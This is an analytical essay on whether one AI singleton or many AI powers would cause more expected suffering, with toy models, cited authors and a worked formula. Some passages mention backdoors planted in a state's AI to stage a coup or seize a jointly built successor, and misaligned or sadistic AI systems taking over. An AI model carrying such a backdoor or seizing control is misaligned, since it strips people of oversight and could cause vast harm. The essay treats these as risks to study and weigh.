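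*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, questions whether a state that won an AI race would remain stable, since an engineer or a hacker could install a backdoor in its AI and use it for a sudden coup. Such a coup might involve little fighting, but the new ruler could have very different values. If each ruler had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being sadistic, the chance that at least one of 100 successive rulers was sadistic would be about 10 per cent, though frequent coups would also shorten each cruel ruler's reign.

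A subject with no hope of overthrowing the singleton could still try extortion. Suppose Alice threatens to torture simulated minds before the police can seize her computers. She could run the minds fast enough to fit years of suffering into a single day. But if the singleton gave in, it could take back what it had given her as soon as the victims were safe. Alice would gain only from a concession that the singleton couldn't reverse, such as a spacecraft too fast to catch. A strong singleton can remove most of the incentive for extortion, but not for the few threats that could win such a concession. It would also have to find and stop subjects who wanted to hurt someone and made no demands.

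### Meeting another civilization

A singleton becomes one of two powers when it meets another civilization that it cannot control. The causes of war that Fearon described could then return in a worse form. The two civilizations would have no shared history from which to judge each other's strength or intentions. If they were 1,000 light years apart, anything they observed about each other would be 1,000 years out of date.

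A singleton might build weapons to prepare for such a meeting, so it might still use some of the resources that an arms race would consume. How many weapons it built would depend on how likely it thought a meeting was.

A divided civilization could meet aliens too, so this risk doesn't give it an advantage over a singleton. Its members might disagree about how to respond, and the aliens could make deals with some against the others. A singleton could negotiate as one power. But a ruthless civilization could extort a compassionate singleton just as Alice extorts Bob, and there would be no higher authority to punish the threat.

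### Threats without any contact

Some theories of rational choice imply that even singletons too far apart to affect one another might have reasons to cooperate or make threats. Suppose two copies of a program are in sealed rooms, each deciding whether to help the other. Neither can influence the other, but because they run the same code on the same information, each can infer that the other will choose as it does, which these theories treat as a reason to help. Two distant civilizations that could predict each other's reasoning might cooperate in the same way, each producing some of what the other values. Philosophers call this *acausal trade* because neither side causes the other to do anything.

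A threat would work similarly. Suppose Carol rules a distant civilization and wants others to build monuments to her. She resolves to torture simulated minds if she predicts that a compassionate singleton somewhere would refuse. She never sends a message, so the singleton would have to work out that Carol probably exists, what she wants, and what she will do if it refuses.

This may not happen. Many theorists hold that an agent should consider only what its choice would cause, and on that view the singleton should ignore Carol because nothing it does can affect her. Even if it accepts the other theories, it can imagine countless possible rulers, some of whom would punish it for building the monuments, and it may have no good reason to obey one rather than another.

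Carol also has little to gain from threatening a singleton that ignores all such threats. She chooses her policy by predicting the singleton's response, so if she predicted it accurately, she would not make the threat. That prediction might require her to simulate a mind as complex as her own. If she predicted wrongly, she might still torture the simulated minds, but she would use up resources without frightening anyone who could observe her.

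Such threats may still be possible despite these doubts. But neither uniting nor dividing a civilization would prevent distant agents from making them, so the threats are a weak reason to prefer either arrangement.

### Becoming one power by agreement

A singleton could also form without a war. Bostrom suggests that support for one might grow gradually if problems such as arms races became more urgent, or suddenly after a catastrophe. The League of Nations and the United Nations were both founded after world wars, though neither became a singleton. All advanced cultures might also come to accept the same values and form a singleton without a formal agreement. Those values would have to include rules for sharing resources, because cultures that agreed on everything else could still fight over territory.

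Agreement is easier if winning a race is less attractive than it looks. In the earlier arms-race example, a power that armed alone got 12 units, while two unarmed powers got 10 each. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that the race to superintelligence is instead a *trust dilemma*, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. Suppose a power that armed alone got only 8 units because it risked losing control of its own AI, and the other payoffs stayed the same. Each power would then do best to hold back if it thought the other was more than 50 per cent likely to do so.

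*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) makes a related argument using a model of two purely self-interested states that each choose whether to race or pause. Their choice depends on the gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control of superintelligence, and uncertainty about the technology. Self-interest can lead both to pause, but they remain separate powers, and either may resume racing.

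A weaker state that joins the strongest power's alliance is also an unequal partner. AI Scenarios describes a "Vassal's Wager", in which a weaker state supports one superpower and hopes that it wins the AI race. If the superpower wins, the weaker state has no way to make it keep its promises.

A jointly built successor, Clifton's "value handshake", could solve this problem. In the first bargaining example, A had a 60 per cent chance of winning a war in which each side would lose resources worth 0.1 of the prize. A and B could instead build an AI that used 60 per cent of the resources for A's goals and 40 per cent for B's, then hand over all their weapons to it. Each would get 0.1 more than it could expect from war. An ordinary treaty might break down if A later grew stronger, but this agreement would not, since A would no longer exist as a separate power. Both sides would need to inspect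 the successor very carefully, because one of them could use a backdoor to seize control.

The successor could still give a compassionate minority some influence, which is one of the main benefits of divided power. Suppose ten powers with equal resources merge, and only one cares about digital workers. If treating all the workers decently takes 1 per cent of total resources, that power's 10 per cent share can cover it. In a divided civilization, the compassionate power could use the same amount to help the workers, but others might then create miserable workers to make it give up more resources for their relief. The successor would have no reason to do this, because the resources it extracted would already be its own.

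Cruel powers would also bring their goals to the merger. If a cruel power contributed 1 per cent of the resources and the successor used that share as the cruel power wished, 1 per cent of all resources might go to torture. The expected share would be the same if the powers fought for supremacy instead and the cruel one had a 1 per cent chance of winning everything. The other powers could do better by offering it something else in return for a ban on torture. But if they offered cruel powers extra concessions, agents might pretend to be cruel, and those that made threats during the negotiations could gain a permanently larger share.

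A merger would also end competition between different ideas about which minds can feel. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately maintain a variety of societies within its borders. The founders could require the successor to do this, and to change how it treats digital minds if new evidence shows that they suffer. However, rules that allow such changes could also let factions rewrite the original bargain. The founders would have to decide which promises to make permanent while still letting the successor correct serious mistakes.

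A peaceful merger protects victims only if at least one party cares about them, or if helping them serves some other purpose. Two indifferent powers could merge, destroy their weapons and never threaten anyone again, yet still keep their digital workers in misery.

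## Adding up the expected suffering under each arrangement

Suppose 1 in 100 of the AI systems that might come to power is sadistic. If one system takes everything, there is a 1 per cent chance that a sadist will control all resources. If many systems share power equally, sadists should control about 1 per cent of the resources. As long as the suffering a sadist causes grows in proportion to its resources, expected suffering is the same in both cases.

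Tomasik's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013) uses the same arithmetic to value a share of the future. In one example, agents that want flourishing minds race against agents that want paperclips. If an agent values each extra unit of resources as much as the last, a chance p of winning everything is worth as much to it as a guaranteed share p. Likewise, if the suffering a sadistic agent causes is proportional to its resources, the expected suffering is the same in both cases.

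### The same average with a different spread

If each power has an independent 1 per cent chance of being sadistic, a singleton has a 99 per cent chance of containing no sadistic power and a 1 per cent chance of being ruled entirely by one. With 100 equal powers, the chance that none is sadistic is only 37 per cent, but the chance that sadists control more than 5 per cent of resources is about 1 in 2,000. With 10,000 equal powers, some are almost certainly sadistic, and they almost certainly control close to 1 per cent of resources.

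Dividing power therefore makes it much more likely that at least one power is cruel, but much less likely that all of them are. This depends on the powers having different values, since 100 copies of one system would have the same spread of outcomes as a singleton.

### What breaks the tie

Threats can cause suffering even if nobody is sadistic. If threateners torture as efficiently as sadists do, powers that use 0.5 per cent of all resources to carry out threats cause as much suffering as sadists who use the same share for torture.

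Selection can change the share of resources that sadists control. If they start with 1 per cent and torture slows their growth from 5 to 4 per cent a year, as in the earlier example, their share after a century is about 0.4 per cent. If ruthlessness instead helps them grow by 5 per cent a year while the others grow by 4, their share is about 2.6 per cent after a century and 55 per cent after five centuries.

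A contest to become the singleton also selects for certain values. If sadists make up 1 per cent of the contestants but each is three times as likely to win as anyone else, the chance of a sadistic singleton is about 3 per cent. However, whatever abilities help them win might also get them more than 1 per cent of a divided world.

Neighbours might stop a cruel power, or at least restrain it. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risk factors for s-risks*, Baumann warns that a civilization might be secure enough to prevent invasions but unable to stop its members from doing terrible things inside their own territory. Tomasik suggests dividing space so that every galaxy contains a proportionate mix of the competing factions. Each faction could then watch the others locally, without waiting millions of years for inspectors to report back. But the factions would also be within easy reach of each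 other's weapons, so this arrangement could prevent some hidden cruelty but also cause more wars.

Neighbours could also bargain for better treatment. Tomasik imagines two groups with equal chances of controlling the future. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, including the suffering in them, while animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering even if most habitats disappear. If they fight for total control, each can expect 50 per cent of what it wants. But they might agree to remove 60 per cent of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, and to replace some others with robots or simulations that don't suffer. Each side might then get 60 per cent of what it wants.

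This works because the two sides' values are not exact opposites. A power that wants only suffering has nothing to trade with one that wants only to prevent it, but a sadist with other interests might accept a deal. Suppose it enjoys a unit of resources spent on palaces half as much as a unit spent on torture. It would give up torture if it received one extra unit for every unit it had planned to spend on torture. If sadists hold 1 per cent of all resources, compensating them all at this rate would take at most another 1 per cent. As in a merger, though, others might then pretend to be cruel.

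Finally, a sadist with a hundred times the resources may not cause a hundred times the suffering. A vengeful ruler, for example, might want to punish only a fixed list of enemies. If suffering grows with the square root of a sadist's resources, 100 equal powers cause ten times as much expected suffering as a singleton. If it grows with the square, perhaps because torture is much more efficient on a large scale, 100 powers cause only a hundredth as much.

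Great wealth may make the proportional case more realistic. In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that extremely rich agents will spend most of any further wealth on whatever they don't tire of. They use this argument to ask whether the rich will become more altruistic, and point out that people may also have an endless appetite for things like shrines to themselves. An appetite for cruelty could be endless too. A ruler with a mild but insatiable desire to punish might first satisfy all its other wants and then spend almost all its remaining wealth on punishment. Sharing power would not prevent this if each ruler's share were still vast.

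### When a singleton causes more suffering

These effects can be combined in a simple formula. Let s be the chance that a singleton is sadistic, and m the share of resources that sadists would control in a divided civilization, allowing for selection and restraint by neighbours. Let h be the suffering that a sadist causes with each unit of resources it holds. A divided civilization also spends a share c of its resources on conflict, and each unit spent this way causes t units of suffering. If total resources equal 1, the expected suffering is

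sh under a singleton, and mh + ct under many powers.

A singleton is therefore worse if

(s − m)h > ct.

The left side is the singleton's extra chance of having bad values, multiplied by the suffering those values cause. The right side is the share of resources spent on conflict, multiplied by the suffering that conflict causes. If s and m are equal, any harmful conflict makes the divided civilization worse.

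The condition is simpler if the only conflict is the torture of minds to carry out threats, and threateners and sadists are equally good at causing suffering. Suppose a sadist uses a fraction f of its resources for torture, so that h = ft. A singleton is then worse if

(s − m)f > c.

The comparison no longer depends on the amount of suffering per unit of resources, so we don't need to know how many minds a star could support or how likely those minds are to feel. The table gives two sets of invented numbers. Suffering is measured on a scale where 100 represents a civilization that uses all its resources for torture.

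| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a singleton is sadistic (s) | 2% | 5% |
| Sadists' share of a divided civilization (m) | 1% | 1% |
| Share of its resources a sadist uses for torture (f) | 10% | 50% |
| Share of all resources used to carry out threats (c) | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Expected suffering under a singleton | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Expected suffering under many powers | 0.6 | 0.6 |

In the first case, many powers cause three times as much suffering as a singleton does. This might happen if people choose the singleton's values carefully and independent powers often fail to settle their disputes. In the second case, a singleton causes about four times as much suffering as many powers do. This could happen if coups favour cruel people and most independent powers adopt surrogate goals or other methods that make failed threats harmless.

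The first verdict would reverse only if the share of resources used for threats fell below 0.1 per cent, and the second only if it rose above 2 per cent. Even 2 per cent would be a small military budget for a human state, but here all of it would be used to harm victims, with none going to unused weapons.

Suffering among ordinary workers could also change the result. If an arms race led indifferent powers to use miserable workers whom an indifferent singleton would not need, those workers' suffering would add to the total for the arrangement with many powers. In the second case, an extra 1.9 units would make the two arrangements equally bad. A war fought to create the singleton would add to the singleton's total, but it would happen only once, whereas competition between powers might last for billions of years.

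### Risk aversion

Some people would prefer a certain loss to a small chance of a catastrophe even if the average were the same. One way to represent this preference is to square the amount of suffering in each outcome before averaging. In the original comparison, which assumed no conflict and a 1 per cent chance of sadism, the resulting average is about 50 times as high for a singleton as for 100 independent powers.

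Risk aversion can reverse a ranking based on averages, but it favours many powers only if their conflicts are frequent and small. In the first case in the table, a singleton has a 2 per cent chance of causing 10 units of suffering, so its squared score is 0.02 × 10² = 2. If threats in the divided civilization reliably cause 0.5 units, the score for 100 powers is about 0.37, which makes them the better choice. But if the same average comes from a 5 per cent chance of a threat that causes 10 units, their score is about 5.1, and the singleton is better again.

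The case for risk aversion about suffering is also disputable. A victim's pain is just as severe when there are fewer other victims. If we care about each victim equally, a 1 per cent chance of a trillion victims is as bad as a certainty of ten billion. Suffering could last forever in a civilization with nobody left to correct it, which is a good reason to use a larger value for h, but squaring the total as well would count the same fact twice.

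The Center for Reducing Suffering, a research group, suggests a less demanding reason to worry about the worst outcomes, which is that people who disagree about which future to aim for could still agree to keep a safe distance from the worst ones. It also cites an analogy that compares preventing extinction to buying more lottery tickets when some of the prizes are terrible. Reducing the risk of those prizes improves every ticket, whether or not we want more tickets.

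The powers' attitudes to risk affect how much they fight. Tomasik observes that an egoist who wants one immortal copy of itself gains little from owning the whole universe, so it should accept a small but certain share. Both sides can gain from a deal even if only one is this cautious, as a homeowner and an insurance company can. An agent whose utility is the square of its share of resources would rather gamble, because a 50 per cent chance of everything is worth 0.5 to it and a certain half is worth only 0.25. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare, but one of them might be enough to start a war for supremacy.

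### Who prefers which arrangement

The Center on Long-Term Risk leans towards a single dominant power when it considers only failures of cooperation, because such a power makes conflict less likely, at least once it has achieved dominance. The Center adds that the full analysis is probably more complicated, since scholars of international relations have long debated which distributions of power are safest. This preference is based only on the suffering from conflict, the right-hand side of the condition, and leaves out the chance that the single power would be cruel.

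Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer many powers for the sake of human survival and influence, but they don't estimate how digital minds would fare. They point out that readers who consider a single power safer can reverse each of their recommendations. Someone who agreed with them about human survival but gave priority to digital minds might also have to reverse the recommendations.

MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about concentrated power as well as threats. They think the most promising route to an excellent future is trade between groups with different moral views. If only a few people hold power, the correct moral view is less likely to have a supporter among them. A surprising number of people who read their drafts thought that even a global dictator would probably work out what was good and do it. MacAskill and Moorhouse are more doubtful, because a dictator might ask its superintelligent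 advisers only how to get what it already wants.

Millidge expects several powers and sees advantages in having them. If the first AI system has bad values, people can learn from the mistake and build a better system, whereas with a singleton they get only one attempt. Other systems might also contain a dangerous one, as societies contain criminals, unless attack is much easier than defence. But Millidge thinks competition and random drift could gradually move AI systems away from human values, even if they all started out friendly. Better defences could also both help and harm, since they would stop a dangerous AI from taking over but also keep a friendly AI from disarming its dangerous rivals. Millidge leaves open which arrangement would be better.

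Authors who focus on suffering don't all favour the same side either. Baumann worries that powerful factions with strongly opposed values may ignore everyone else's moral concerns, especially if they have no sympathy for each other's perspectives. This is a reason to fear a hostile division of power, but such a faction could be just as dangerous after winning. Sotala and Gloor (2017) argue that a superintelligence could either prevent astronomical suffering or cause it, which makes its values more important than whether it rules alone.

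Tomasik favours compromise, backed by stronger global governance. In *A Lower Bound on the Importance of Promoting Cooperation* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2014), he suggests that protecting digital minds would probably require laws or norms in a stable society, and he finds it hard to imagine concern for them surviving in a lawless competition. He also argues that governments working together could stop small groups from building an AI to serve their own peculiar ideologies. An unbreakable compromise would create a singleton with values negotiated by many groups rather than set by the winner of a race alone.

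A compromise that satisfies most people might still allow much suffering. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik estimates a 70 per cent chance that human or post-human colonization of space would cause more suffering than it reduced, leaving aside the effects of compromise. People who want to colonize space and those who fear the result would have to bargain over safeguards, and Tomasik accepts that the more powerful side gets more of what it wants in such bargains.

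### Whether anyone can estimate these numbers

Tomasik has tried to quantify part of the problem by imagining two superpowers with equal chances of winning an AI race. The future would contain X suffering if one won and 1.02X if the other did, so a winner-take-all race leads to 1.01X on average. He supposes that a compromise could reduce this to 1.009X, because each side could first make the changes that mattered most to it. That is a reduction of only about 1 part in 1,000, but the amount of suffering prevented could be enormous if the future contained enough minds.

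He then multiplies this by many other guesses and estimates that one year of work on international cooperation might prevent 60,000 years of suffering. He guesses there is a 1 in 10 billion chance that people today can influence so vast a future. If the chance were 1 in 100,000, the estimate would be 6 billion years. He also gave humanity only a 20 per cent chance of developing strong AI within a few centuries if nothing else destroyed it first. Tomasik chose low figures on purpose, but that one now looks far too low. He calls his numbers "noisy and arbitrary" and warns against using the result to compare projects.

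Anything that multiplies suffering equally under both arrangements cancels out, which makes it easier to compare one power with many, but the comparison still depends on quantities that nobody has measured. In the first case in the table, the break-even share of resources used for threats is 0.1 per cent. If we know only that the true share is between 0.01 and 1 per cent, we can't tell which side of the condition is larger, even if we know every other number exactly.

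Evidence about values is almost as thin as evidence about threats. We can learn something about cruel humans from historical dictators, but that sample is small and includes no AIs. DiGiovanni cites a case in which a bug reversed an AI's training goal. OpenAI had meant to train a language model to avoid answers that people rated poorly, but the bug made it produce as many of them as possible. The incident shows that such a mistake can happen, but it is little evidence of how often one would survive testing in a system powerful enough to rule a civilization.

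Experts disagree even about orders of magnitude. Sotala and Gloor consider risks of astronomical suffering comparable to the risk of extinction in both probability and severity, while DiGiovanni considers the worst of them much less likely than extinction. Part of the difference may come from which outcomes they count, since a future can contain astronomical suffering without being among the worst possible.

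The numbers also depend on one another. Better methods of binding an AI's future conduct could reduce c by letting rivals keep their treaties, but could also increase h by helping a sadistic ruler stay in power. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering*, notes more generally that reducing one risk may increase another. For example, merging every power into one could reduce c to zero while raising the chance that a cruel ruler controls all resources.

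Some philosophers think such problems leave us *clueless* about the distant future, meaning that we can't tell whether our actions will make it better or worse. DiGiovanni replies that we may not have to predict every event over millions of years. If the world is likely to enter a state that lasts for a very long time, such as stable rule by one AI system, we could try to influence which lasting state it enters, and we would need to predict the effects of our actions only until then. But DiGiovanni acknowledges that it might still be very hard to tell which of these states are more likely to lead to astronomical suffering.
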